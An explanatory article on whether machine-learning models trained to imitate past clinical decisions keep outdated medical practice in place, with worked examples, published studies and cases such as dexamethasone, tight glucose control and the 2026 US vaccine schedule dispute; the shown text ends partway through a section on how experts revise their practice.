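# Models trained on past expert decisions, and whether they keep practice from changing

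## What a model learns from recorded expert decisions

An imitation model is a machine-learning model that reproduces the decisions experts made in past cases. Its developers collect records of the situations that doctors, judges or robot operators faced and the actions they chose, then adjust the model until it gives those actions a high probability. The model can then suggest what an expert would probably do in a new case. Hospitals routinely keep such records, so medicine is an obvious place to try the method.

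Medical practice changes as trials overturn established treatments and regulators withdraw drugs, but records from before a change don't reflect it. Some researchers therefore worry that a model trained on past decisions will keep recommending old treatments, and that doctors who rely on it will keep using them. Whether they are right depends partly on what the model learns from the records during training.

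### Training on cases and decisions

Each training record is a pair. There is a case x, which in medicine might hold the patient's age, test results and earlier diagnoses, and there is the decision a that the expert made. From many such pairs the model estimates p(a | x), the probability of each possible decision given the case. Training is a search for the parameters θ (the model's adjustable numbers) that make this quantity as small as possible over n records:

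−(1/n) × Σ log p_θ(a_i | x_i)

The logarithm of a probability near 1 is near 0, and it drops steeply as the probability approaches 0. The total therefore grows quickly when the model gives little probability to what the expert did. Computer scientists call this training method behavioural cloning, and *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) credits it to work by Pomerleau in 1989. In the standard setting, the model learns from a fixed set of cases and decisions without knowing the reward, a score for how well things turned out, and the formula above has no term for it.

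Models are usually expected to learn good decisions from expert records because the expert is assumed to act optimally, which would mean that the demonstrations contain the correct action. Santana (2025) describes this assumption of behavioural cloning in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, which deals with robots and virtual characters. There, a person might demonstrate a task by steering the machine with a joystick, and the right way to cross a room changes little from year to year. In a clinic, the right decision can change, so the same assumption can be true in 2019 and false in 2023.

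Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, puts the medical version in two lines of mathematics. Let X stand for the patient's characteristics, T for the treatment, U for the patient's utility (how good the result is for that patient, side effects included) and π for a policy, meaning a rule that assigns treatments to patients. What the patient needs is:

choose π to maximise E_π[U(T, X)]

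What imitation does is:

choose π to minimise KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the policy of the clinicians who produced the records, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. U no longer appears. Weisenthal imagines a medical community that prescribes statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, based on cholesterol levels alone. A model that imitates this community will prescribe the same way, and its training does not use the patients' heart attacks or even their later cholesterol readings.

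Weisenthal sees some value in imitation. When the clinicians in the records followed good evidence, a model that copies their decisions also reflects that evidence, and departing from standard practice has its own dangers. But the model gets the evidence only indirectly, and that evidence is no newer than the decisions.

### Decision labels and outcome labels

In machine learning, a label is what a model learns to predict. A decision label records what the expert did, and an outcome label records what happened to the patient afterwards.

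Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients whose inputs to the model are the same. Doctors gave drug A to 800 of them and drug B to the other 200. If the model gives A probability q, the average loss is −(0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q)), which is smallest at q = 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.50 at q = 0.8, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.64 at q = 0.95. So the model learns to give A a probability of 0.8, the rate at which the doctors chose it.

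Suppose that 560 of the 800 patients on A recovered (70%), as did 170 of the 200 on B (85%). The model was not trained on these outcomes, so it still gives A a probability of 0.8. It would do the same if the recovery rates were swapped and A were the better drug. If a trial five years later found that A damages the heart, the 1,000 pairs would not change, and neither would the model. A tool that displays only the most likely choice makes this slightly worse, because it shows A for all of these patients, even though doctors chose B for one in five.

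A model that learned from the outcome labels would favour B here. That conclusion is fair only if doctors gave the two drugs to similar patients, and perhaps they saved B for the healthier ones. Weisenthal points out that no amount of recorded data can prove that the records include every relevant difference between the two groups.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes other faults in outcome labels, using the example of child-abuse hotlines. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the risk models in use predict whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. Using removal as the label misses the many children at risk whose families a social worker could help without removing them. The label is also missing for every call that nobody investigated.

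De-Arteaga and colleagues propose training on the experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree, and on outcomes elsewhere. On the hotline data, this improved precision for the high-risk cases that the removal label had failed to capture. They acknowledge that experts can agree because they share a mistaken belief, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out. This is a serious limitation for the problem of old practice, because a treatment that everyone used until a trial overturned it can't be distinguished in the records from one that everyone used because it worked.

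A model trained on past clinical decisions can learn the doctors' mistakes, an error that Zikos and DeLellis (2018) named "historical decision" bias in *CDSS-RM*, a set of design principles for clinical decision support. In their example, three patients with a cough were diagnosed with flu, and three who were short of breath were diagnosed with COPD, a chronic lung disease. A model that learns to predict flu from a cough and COPD from shortness of breath gets a perfect test score. But doctors had misdiagnosed two of the six patients, and the data don't show which two, so the model repeats both mistakes and is scored as correct. Zikos and DeLellis would rather have the system pick the therapy that improved similar patients in the past.

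Unlike those two patients' doctors, who were wrong at the time, the doctors who prescribed drug A may have been right by the best evidence then available. A model that copies their decisions still becomes wrong later. This is harder to guard against than copied mistakes, because an audit of the records at the time of training would find no errors.

### The Pennsylvania primary-care model

*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Pennsylvania model that used data from 707,598 primary-care encounters with 63,176 patients aged 65 or over. For each visit, a neural network receives the patient's demographics, vital signs, laboratory results and medications, plus diagnoses and notes from the previous 12 months and the symptoms from the visit itself. It outputs a probability for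 each of 669 diagnoses and each of 1,000 orders, such as laboratory tests, scans and referrals. The labels are the diagnoses and orders the clinician entered at that visit.

The Pennsylvania team trained its model to imitate clinicians because supervised learning normally needs a correct answer for each case, and in primary care there often isn't one. Many decisions are made without a definitive diagnosis, and having experts settle hundreds of thousands of visits afterwards would cost too much. Three years earlier, *Chess lessons* (Weissman, Ungar and Halpern, 2023) had argued for imitation by comparing medicine with chess. Chess has well-defined rules, and a program can easily learn which strategies win, but human biology has no such clear rules and expert clinicians frequently disagree. Weissman and Ungar also worked on the Pennsylvania paper, and its model predicts what a patient's clinicians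 would do rather than what the patient actually has.

There is also an argument for copying a crowd. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that combining several physicians' diagnoses of a case was more accurate than relying on individual physicians, and that accuracy rose with the size of the group. Averaging works when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes cancel, but it can't correct a mistake they all make. Superseded practice, a way of deciding that better evidence or new conditions have replaced, is a shared mistake because almost everybody followed it before the change.

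Streiffer and colleagues trained on visits from July 2015 to June 2021, tuned on visits from the following year, and tested on visits from July 2022 to June 2023. Testing only on cases later than the training data, called a temporal split, mimics real use better than testing on a random sample. The training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the training data, was the end of June 2021.

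Their main measure is the c-statistic, the chance that the model ranks a case where the clinician entered an item above one where the clinician did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Test year 2022–2023 | Diagnoses | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic, all items pooled | 0.995 | 0.812 |
| c-statistic, every item weighted equally | 0.896 | 0.786 |
| F1 score, all items pooled | 0.904 | 0.305 |
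| F1 score, every item weighted equally | 0.384 | 0.029 |

The F1 score combines the share of the model's suggestions that the clinician had also entered with the share of the clinician's entries that the model suggested, here counting any item with a probability above 25% as a suggestion. The pooled c-statistic makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because half of all visits include a diagnosis of hypertension and most items are very rare, so a model can rank most items correctly just by knowing how common each one is. Still, the diagnosis figures are high, and the probabilities are accurate. Across all diagnoses, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency was about a quarter of a percentage point. Where clinicians entered a diagnosis 80% of the time, the model gives a probability close to 0.8, as in the drug example.

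When the team removed patients' earlier diagnoses from the input, the equally weighted c-statistic fell from 0.896 to 0.651 for diagnoses and from 0.786 to 0.658 for orders. Removing anything else made only a modest difference. Much of the model's accuracy therefore probably comes from carrying forward what a doctor had already concluded. This is reasonable, since a patient who had diabetes last year usually still has it this year, but it means that past decisions serve as both the label the model learns to predict and its strongest clue.

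Agreement with clinicians is a limited test of a clinical tool, so the team also had ten primary-care clinicians review 799 visits from the test year. For each visit, the reviewer saw one list of diagnoses and orders without knowing its source. The list came from the model, from the clinician who handled the visit, or from a version of the model trained further on the visits of 25 clinicians whom colleagues had nominated as especially good diagnosticians. Reviewers marked the items they disagreed with and added any that were missing.

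Reviewers raised a median of one objection per visit to the diagnoses from each of the three sources. The main model and the real clinicians differed by about 0.3 objections on average, within the margin of one that the team had set in advance as equivalent. The models did worse on orders, with a median of one objection for the main model and two for the version based on nominated colleagues, compared with zero for the clinicians. The main model's average gap from the clinicians was 1.3, outside the margin. Its order lists were also longer, with a median of six items against four, which gave reviewers more to object to. Imitating these admired diagnosticians brought no overall gain, though the authors can't tell whether those clinicians are better or just see different patients.

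The review is decent evidence that the model's diagnoses look like a competent colleague's, but weak evidence that they are correct. Doctors often overlook depression, delirium and heart failure in older patients, and the authors expect the model to overlook them too. The review also cannot detect superseded practice, because the reviewers will approve of any habit they share with the doctors in the records, even one that a later trial will discredit.

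The paper acknowledges that changing practice and new tests may limit how long the results hold, and recommends periodic re-evaluation. The model can predict only the 1,000 most frequent orders in its training data, so it cannot assign any probability to a test that clinics first adopted in 2022.

Other hospital models share the basic design. *ClinicNet* (2020) predicts which medications, procedures and consultations a hospital doctor will order, much as a shopping site predicts purchases. Its suggestions were more accurate than checklists written by human committees. If accuracy means matching what doctors go on to order, a committee would score worse for updating its checklist before common practice changed.

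In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) train a model to imitate the adjustments clinicians make to the machines that support children with failing hearts or lungs. Their data cover 78 patients but don't record the adjustments, so they infer them. For example, they count a change of more than 10% in oxygen concentration within an hour as a decision. They note that the data contain no explicit reward signal. They look for situations in which the model and the clinicians disagree, and treat these disagreements as the model's errors. Imitation learning uses the clinicians' decisions as the standard, so a disagreement counts as an error even if the model's choice would have been better.

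All of these models reflect where their data was recorded as well as when. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (2026) reviews work by Alami and colleagues, who call it "clinical tropism" when an AI system reproduces the routines and priorities of the settings that generated its data.

### From old records to unchanged practice

In an early clinical statement of this worry, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) lists "reinforcement of outmoded practice" among the risks of AI. Its example is a decision-support system that carries on as before after regulators withdraw a drug for safety reasons, because it has no historical data on the alternative. Older systems avoided this problem because they ran on explicit rules that people could edit. A learned model needs new data, which don't yet exist when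 practice changes suddenly. More recently, *AI-driven nanomedicine for cancer theranostics* (2026), a review of cancer treatment, counts outdated recommendations among the under-appreciated risks of clinical AI.

A drug that stays on sale after a trial has shown that it doesn't help is a more troubling case than the withdrawn drug, though the withdrawn drug illustrates the mechanism clearly. Pharmacies stop dispensing a withdrawn drug, so doctors will switch whatever the model recommends, and everybody will notice that the tool has become useless. Nothing forces doctors to stop prescribing a drug that is still on sale, and the model's advice to use it still looks like ordinary good practice.

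The full argument goes further than Challen and colleagues did, because it covers the doctors as well as the model. It has five premises:

1. An imitation model reproduces decisions that experts made up to a certain date.
2. After that date, the right decision changes for some cases.
3. Experts change their decisions by learning from outcomes, in trials or in their own patients.
4. An imitation model does not learn from outcomes, so only further expert decisions can correct it.
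5. Once experts follow the model, their further decisions repeat its advice.

Therefore practice stays as it was.

The training procedure guarantees the first premise. The others are claims about medicine and people, and each can fail separately. If doctors mostly ignore the model, they will move to the better treatment, the records will come to reflect their new decisions, and a retrained model will follow some time later. This lag may be tolerable. If nobody retrains the model, it freezes and recommends superseded practice for as long as it is in use, but doctors may have moved on. The argument's conclusion, lock-in, follows only if doctors keep to the old practice because they follow the model. The fourth premise can also fail because developers can remove a drug from the list by hand or train on outcomes as well, and then the model is no longer a pure imitator.

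The third and fifth premises are also in tension. Experts who are still learning from outcomes have a reason to overrule the model, but if they always follow it, they have less and less to learn from. In the drug example, if every doctor accepts the top recommendation, no patient receives B any more, so the hospital's own records can never show that B was better. The evidence would have to come from a trial or a regulator, and a doctor would have to be willing to act on it against the model's advice.

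## Ways in which past practice becomes outdated

The argument's second premise is that the right decision changes for some cases after the training cutoff. Few doctors would dispute this, but different kinds of change, such as a trial discrediting a drug or a committee renaming a tumour, affect a model trained on past decisions in different ways.

Some notation helps to keep them apart. Let x be the case and a the decision, as before, and let y be what happened to the patient afterwards. The probability of a complete record is a product of three factors:

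P(x, a, y) = P(x) × P(a | x) × P(y | x, a)

P(x) is the mix of cases that arrive, P(a | x) describes which actions experts choose in those cases, and P(y | x, a) is the effect of an action on such patients. An imitation model estimates only P(a | x). Any of the three can change after the training cutoff, and so can the meaning of the words doctors use to record x and a, such as "hypertension" or "carcinoma".

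### Six dated changes

**A new trial contradicts the evidence for a treatment.** In 2001 a trial in Leuven, Belgium, reported that using insulin to keep the blood sugar of surgical intensive-care patients in the normal range cut deaths in the unit from 8.0% to 4.6%. Many hospitals adopted the practice. In 2009 *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* reported the results of NICE-SUGAR, a trial of about 6,100 patients, in which 27.5% died within 90 days under tight control and 24.9% under looser control.

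Insulin presumably affected patients the same way in 2008 and 2010, so P(y | x, a), the probability of an outcome given the patient and the treatment, did not change. Doctors' knowledge of insulin's effects changed, and they changed their treatment choices in response. This kind of reversal in medical knowledge does not show up in hospital records until doctors act on it.

Past practice can become outdated when a guideline moves a threshold. In November 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their definition of high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. *Potential U.S. Population Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA High Blood Pressure Guideline* (Muntner, Carey and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the new definition raised the share of American adults with hypertension from about 32% to about 46%, though nobody's blood pressure had changed. The share for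 whom the guideline recommended drugs rose much less, from about 34% to about 36%.

The University of Pennsylvania's primary-care model learned from 72 months of visits, 28 of them before the new definition of hypertension. The records therefore differ on whether a patient at 134/78 has hypertension. Records from after 2017 may also differ, because the American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the new guideline. The old definition also affects the model's inputs, since the model relies heavily on a patient's earlier diagnoses.

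Past practice can become outdated when a new drug arrives. In December 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved sofosbuvir for hepatitis C. Combinations that included it soon cured most patients in about 12 weeks, while the older interferon injections could take most of a year and often failed. A model trained on records up to 2012 cannot recommend sofosbuvir, because the drug is not on its list of possible actions.

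When old records lack a newer treatment, analysing them differently cannot fill the gap. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes importance weighting, which makes training examples count for more when they resemble the patients the model will meet. The method fails if the training data lack some part of the target population. In the paper's example, a heart-failure dataset contains only men, so no weighting can make it represent women. Weighting likewise cannot make up for the absence of sofosbuvir from records made before 2013.

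A treatment can become outdated when a bacterium develops resistance to it. American doctors used to treat gonorrhoea with a single dose of a fluoroquinolone antibiotic. Among heterosexual men in the US surveillance programme, the share of resistant infections rose from 0.6% in 2001 to 6.7% in the first half of 2006, and in April 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending these drugs for gonorrhoea. The same tablet now cured fewer patients of the same kind, so P(y | x, a), the probability of outcome y given patient x and treatment a, had changed. The usual patient record didn't show why, because routine tests detect the bacterium but not its resistance.

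**Supplies run out.** In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded a Baxter factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of the intravenous fluids American hospitals use. Hospitals rationed bags and asked more patients to drink instead. Intravenous fluids worked as well as before, but the shortage changed how best to use them. The need to ration ended once supplies recovered, so a model retrained on that autumn's records would learn to ration at about the time doctors stopped.

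Past diagnoses can become outdated when pathologists redefine a disease. In *Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma*, Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues (2016) followed 109 patients whose thyroid tumours had stayed inside their capsules. After 10 to 26 years, all were alive with no sign of disease. The group dropped "carcinoma" from the name and called the tumour a noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features (NIFTP). Pathologists could therefore have labelled identical slides "carcinoma" in 2014 and "NIFTP" in 2017. Treatment changed too, since a patient without cancer has less need of a second operation or radioactive iodine.

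Changes of coding system have a similar effect on a larger scale. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* that hospitals using different versions of the International Classification of Diseases will score the same algorithm against different labels. American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision on 1 October 2015, three months after the Pennsylvania training records begin.

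| Change | P(x), the mix of cases | P(y given x, a), the effect | P(a given x), experts' choices | Meaning of a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight glucose control, 2009 | same | same, better known | moves | same |
| Blood pressure threshold, 2017 | same at first | same | moves a little | moves |
| Sofosbuvir, 2013 | same | same | moves up from zero | same |
| Resistant gonorrhoea, 2007 | same on record | moves | moves | same |
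| Intravenous fluids, 2024 | same | same | moves, then returns | same |
| NIFTP, 2016 | same | same | moves | moves |

### Covariate shift and concept shift

The mix of cases hardly changes anywhere in the table, though it is the easiest thing to monitor. Machine-learning researchers call a change in this mix, P(x), covariate shift if the relation between the case and the label stays the same, and they call a change in that relation concept shift. For an imitation model the label is the expert's decision, so covariate shift means that doctors treat new kinds of patients by the old rules, and concept shift means that they treat the same kinds of patients by new rules.

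Dockès and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated model that estimates a tumour's volume from a CT scan. If researchers discard the noisy scans, the mix of images changes but a given image still implies the same volume. If they leave out patients who received a low dose of contrast agent, the relation between image and volume changes, because brightness depends on the dose as well as the tumour.

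The term dataset shift is used less consistently. The formula in Chen and colleagues compares only P(x) in training with P(x) in testing, so by that formula the reversal of tight glucose control would not count as a shift. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) defines dataset shift more usefully for this purpose, as changes over time in clinical practice, patient populations and information systems.

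It takes one line to show that the best action can change while P(x) stays the same. With U for the patient's utility, as in Weisenthal's formula, the best action for a case is:

a*(x) = the action a that maximises E[U | x, a]

The best treatment for a disease can change even when the patients look the same. The numbers in this gonorrhoea example are made up. Suppose a tablet cures 98% of patients with a susceptible strain and nobody else, while an injection cures 96% of all patients. Suppose also that the pain and the clinic visit make the injection worth four percentage points less to the patient, which leaves 92. If a share r of infections is resistant, the tablet is worth 98 × (1 − r). At r = 1% that is 97, so the tablet is better. At r = 13% it is about 85, so the injection is better. The best choice changes at about 6%. Patients before and after that change have the same ages, symptoms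 and test results, so a model trained on the earlier patients will go on recommending the tablet.

Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, has no effect here. It weights each old record by the ratio of P(x) in the new population to P(x) in the old one. When the two are equal, every weight is 1 and the model does not change.

Even for covariate shift, weighting helps less than expected. Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict who smoked, using 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested them on 9,000 people with a different age distribution. Weighting improved a linear model but made a more flexible one, which had already learned the pattern at every age, worse.

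A hospital that watches only for unusual patients would therefore miss every change in the table, at least at first, and it could raise an alarm when no practice is out of date. Davis and colleagues describe a Vanderbilt University model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. During its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the median jumped to 136 because the hospital had started running the model on a much broader population. Within the original population, it was still 22.

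### How often guidance changes

Three studies of how long medical guidance stays valid roughly agree. In one of them, *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001) asked experts and searched the literature to check whether 17 American guidelines were still valid. Seven needed a major update and six a minor one. They estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years, and one in ten after 3.6 years.

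*How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) checked 100 systematic reviews, which pool all the trials on a question, for signs that they were outdated, such as a result that gained or lost statistical significance, or new evidence of harm. The median time before such a sign appeared was 5.5 years. For 23% of reviews it appeared within two years, and 7% were already outdated by this measure on the day they were published.

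*The validity of recommendations from clinical guidelines* (Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues, 2014) tracked individual recommendations, which are closer to what a model trained on decisions learns. Of 113 recommendations in Spanish guidelines, 92% were still valid after one year and about 78% after four.

At these rates, a model may be more out of date than its cutoff implies. The midpoint of the Pennsylvania training period is mid-2018, four and a half years before the midpoint of the test year. If visits were spread evenly and counted equally, about one recommendation in five would have lapsed between the typical record and the test year. This estimate is crude because doctors in 2018 did not all follow that year's guidance, and many lapsed recommendations concern the size of a benefit, so their lapse might not change anyone's decision.

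The estimate also leaves out changes that guidelines miss or are slow to reflect. A shortage caused by a flooded factory doesn't lead to a guideline update, and local resistance can rise for years before a national body responds.

### Lag, freeze and lock-in

On 16 June 2020 the RECOVERY trial in Britain announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives in severe Covid-19. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2021) gives the death rates within 28 days. Among patients on a ventilator, 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it. Among patients who received oxygen without ventilation, 23.3% died with the drug and 26.2% without it. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have been harmed, since 17.8% died with the drug and 14.0% without it. The right decision therefore changed for some cases and not for others, although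 the wards had the same kinds of patients before and after the announcement.

Suppose a hospital trains an imitation model on Covid-19 records ending on 15 June 2020. Because the World Health Organization had advised against routine steroids, doctors in this example gave dexamethasone to 8 in 100 ventilated patients. The model learns a probability of 0.08 that a ventilated patient receives the drug. Whether that estimate later changes depends on how the hospital maintains the model.

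If nobody retrains the model, years later it will still give dexamethasone a probability of 0.08 for a patient on a ventilator. Its predictions are frozen, but doctors may have started prescribing the drug on the evening of the announcement and learned to ignore the model. Davis and colleagues found in 2022 that health care still relied mainly on static models, and that some vendors' licences forbid hospitals from retraining them.

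Suppose that the hospital retrains the model every June on all its records, and that doctors decide for themselves. After the announcement they give dexamethasone to 80 in 100 ventilated patients. If the hospital had 1,000 such patients before the result and 4,000 in the year after it, the retrained model's probability for dexamethasone is (80 + 3,200) / 5,000, or about 0.66, and its top recommendation flips after a year's lag. During that year, patients whose doctors trusted the model missed the benefit found in the trial, which was about 12 fewer deaths per 100 ventilated patients.

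The lag would be longer for an older disease. If there were five years of records at 8% and the same number of patients each year, a model retrained annually on all the records would reach 50% only after seven years of the new practice.

In the last version, the hospital still retrains every June, but its doctors follow the model's advice and give dexamethasone to 8 patients in 100. The next year's records show 8%, and the retrained model again gives 0.08. If the screen displays only the most likely choice, nobody gets the drug and the new records are even more uniform. Regular retraining does not prevent this lock-in, because the new data only record decisions that followed the model's advice.

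Testing on recent cases would show when a model has fallen behind practice, but not when it has kept practice from changing. When doctors who decide independently switch to dexamethasone, the recommendations of a model that isn't updated match their decisions less each month. Doctors who follow the model make decisions that match its recommendations almost perfectly, so it would score very well on the newest records.

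It is hard to believe that doctors would always have followed a model's outdated advice on dexamethasone, since Britain's chief medical officers wrote to hospitals about the drug on the day of the announcement and newspapers around the world reported it. A slow rise in resistant infections in one city gets no such publicity, so a model trained on past decisions seems more likely to keep practice from changing there.

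The RECOVERY trial stopped recruiting patients for dexamethasone on 8 June, after randomly assigning 2,104 to the drug and 4,321 to usual care. Hospital records that end on 15 June therefore already contain most of the evidence behind the next day's announcement, including which patients died. A model trained only to imitate doctors' decisions would ignore those deaths and learn from the trial's patients only that doctors sometimes chose dexamethasone.

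### When the guidance itself is in dispute

In each of these cases, most doctors eventually accepted the new practice. American childhood vaccination since 2025 is different, because the official guidance changed and most of the profession refused to follow it.

From 1995 the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) jointly published a single childhood vaccine schedule. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and appointed others. In January 2026 the CDC cut its routine vaccine recommendations from 17 diseases to 11, and the AAP responded with its own schedule covering 18. Both schedules include measles, polio and whooping cough, but the CDC made shots such as hepatitis B, rotavirus and flu optional for most children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pediatricians urge Americans to stick with previous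 vaccine schedule despite CDC’s changes* (2026). By 20 January, the guidelines of 28 states differed from the federal schedule, according to a KFF analysis reported in HealthDay's *Doctors Turn to Pediatric Group's Vaccine Schedule After CDC Changes* (2026).

The federal change did not last long. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, suspended Kennedy's appointments and the committee's changes to the schedule, according to The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. The Defender's publisher, Children's Health Defense, campaigns against the standard schedule and has tried to join the lawsuit. The government appealed. At a hearing in October one of the appeal judges said he couldn't tell what authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*, and the appeal was still pending that month.

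President Trump signed an order on 10 August that again called for 11 recommended vaccines and for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) predicts little immediate effect, given the courts and the states' growing independence from federal advice. The health department missed the order's 8 November deadline for a report on safer vaccines, according to The Defender's *HHS Misses Deadline for Task Force Report on Safer Childhood Vaccines*. Four large medical societies issued their own autumn recommendations without the federal committee.

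Suppose a clinic uses an imitation model trained on paediatricians' decisions up to December 2025 and never retrains it. In January 2026 its advice would begin to contradict the new federal schedule. After the March ruling, with the new schedule suspended and the previous one back in force, its advice would match the federal schedule again. It would closely match the AAP's schedule throughout, apart from small updates such as a new vaccine against the respiratory virus RSV.

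Whether the model was out of date in January depends on what makes a practice outdated. Kennedy said the change followed an exhaustive review of the evidence and brought the United States in line with international consensus. Doctors replied that no new research showed that the dropped vaccines were unsafe or unnecessary. According to CBS News' *American Academy of Pediatrics releases childhood vaccine recommendations that differ from CDC*, the AAP says its schedule reflects disease risks and health care in the United States. That is a reasonable reply, since both may differ in other countries. No trial or change in the diseases prompted the federal schedule, so the paediatricians have the better case on the medical question, and the unchanged model would only conflict with an agency's recommendations.

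This is little evidence in the model's favor, though, because it would have kept recommending the old schedule even if a large trial had found one of the vaccines harmful.

A model trained on 2025 records would also be wrong about matters other than medicine. Insurers' duty to cover a new vaccine depends on a recommendation from the federal committee, as does a pharmacist's right to give it in some states. UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, describes a 63-year-old man with asthma whose doctor advised a newly approved flu vaccine. His insurer would not cover it because the committee had made no recommendation. The 2025 records would not include such obstacles, or the dispute that parents now ask their doctors about.

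Regular retraining could make a model's advice worse. The share of American infants vaccinated against hepatitis B fell from 80% in 2022 to about 66% in 2026, according to a study of electronic records described in The Insider's *В США доля привитых от гепатита B младенцев упала до 66%*. The fall began in 2023, before Kennedy became health secretary, and then sped up. The rate also fell among babies born to infected mothers, for whom the vaccine matters most, from about 98% in 2020 to 94% in the first half of 2026. Vaccination records reflect both the doctor's advice and the parents' choice, but a model trained on them would treat both as the expert's decision. If it were retrained on these records each year, it would give the vaccine a lower probability each time, and it would match the newest data better than a model that was not retrained.

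## How experts revise their practice

A model that recommends superseded practice holds doctors back only if they would otherwise have changed their practice. The argument's third premise is that they would, because experts learn from outcomes, either in trials or in their own patients. Doctors can learn a lot from trials, but how much of it they act on, and how soon, varies enormously from one treatment to the next.

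### How often trials overturn established practice

A medical reversal occurs when better evidence shows that an established treatment or test does not help or does harm. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched fifteen years of JAMA and the Lancet and seven years of the New England Journal of Medicine for reversals. Among 7,036 articles they found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice. Of these, 1,644 tested an established practice, and in 415 of them the practice failed. After checking for systematic reviews that contradicted those trials, the team dropped 19 cases and counted the other 396 as reversals. That is 13% of all the trials and about 24% of the trials of established practice.

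One of the 396 concerns stroke patients, who often develop blood clots in the legs. Doctors gave them thigh-length compression stockings to prevent clots, as national guidelines recommended. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those with stockings developed a clot, against 10.5% of those without. Adverse events affected 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without. A doctor on a stroke ward would have seen nine out of ten patients in stockings stay free of clots and had no reason to suspect that the stockings were not preventing them.

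The 24% cannot be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, and editors of famous journals may prefer surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or they could show its use outside trials, even if few doctors used it. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the reversals; for the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or nobody had written one. The share is lower in cancer medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a similar count for oncology journals from 2009 to 2018, lists 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practice, or 13%.

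Even so, these three journals alone published about 36 reversals a year, calculated by dividing each journal's total by the years searched and adding the results. If that rate held, a model whose training data ended five years ago would miss about 180 reversals. Most would be too specialised to matter in any one clinic, but each would concern a practice that some doctors had followed.

### A fast revision and a slow one

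In the late 1990s about 15 million American women a year took hormones after the menopause, largely because doctors believed that the drugs protected their health. In July 2002 researchers on the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, reported that oestrogen combined with progestin caused cardiovascular disease and other harms. In *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy*, Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford (2004) tracked prescriptions before and after that report. Pharmacies filled 58 million in 1995 and 90 million in 1999. The number held steady until June 2002, then fell month after month. In the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro, the main combined pill, were 66% lower than in the first half of 2002. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains oestrogen alone and which the July results did not cover, fell by 33%. At that pace, total hormone prescriptions for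 2003 would be 57 million, slightly below the 1995 total.

Hospitals took up tight glucose control in intensive care after the Leuven trial of 2001, but in 2009 the NICE-SUGAR trial found that it raised deaths. Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, examined the records of 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive-care units from 2001 to 2012. They counted patients as tightly controlled if their most extreme blood sugar reading on the first day was between 80 and 110 mg/dL. Before Leuven, 17.2% of patients were in this range. Afterwards the share grew by 1.7% a quarter relative to its previous level, which, if it compounded, would have brought it to about 28% by early 2009. After NICE-SUGAR, the share did not change for the remaining three and a half years or so of data.

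Hypoglycaemia did drop by 22.4% immediately after NICE-SUGAR, and it then stayed at the new level. Perhaps units became more careful with insulin without giving up the target. The measure of tight control is crude, because a patient whose readings all lie between 80 and 110 may never have needed insulin, and that presumably explains most of the 17.2%. But the measure detected the rise after 2001, so it should have detected a comparable fall.

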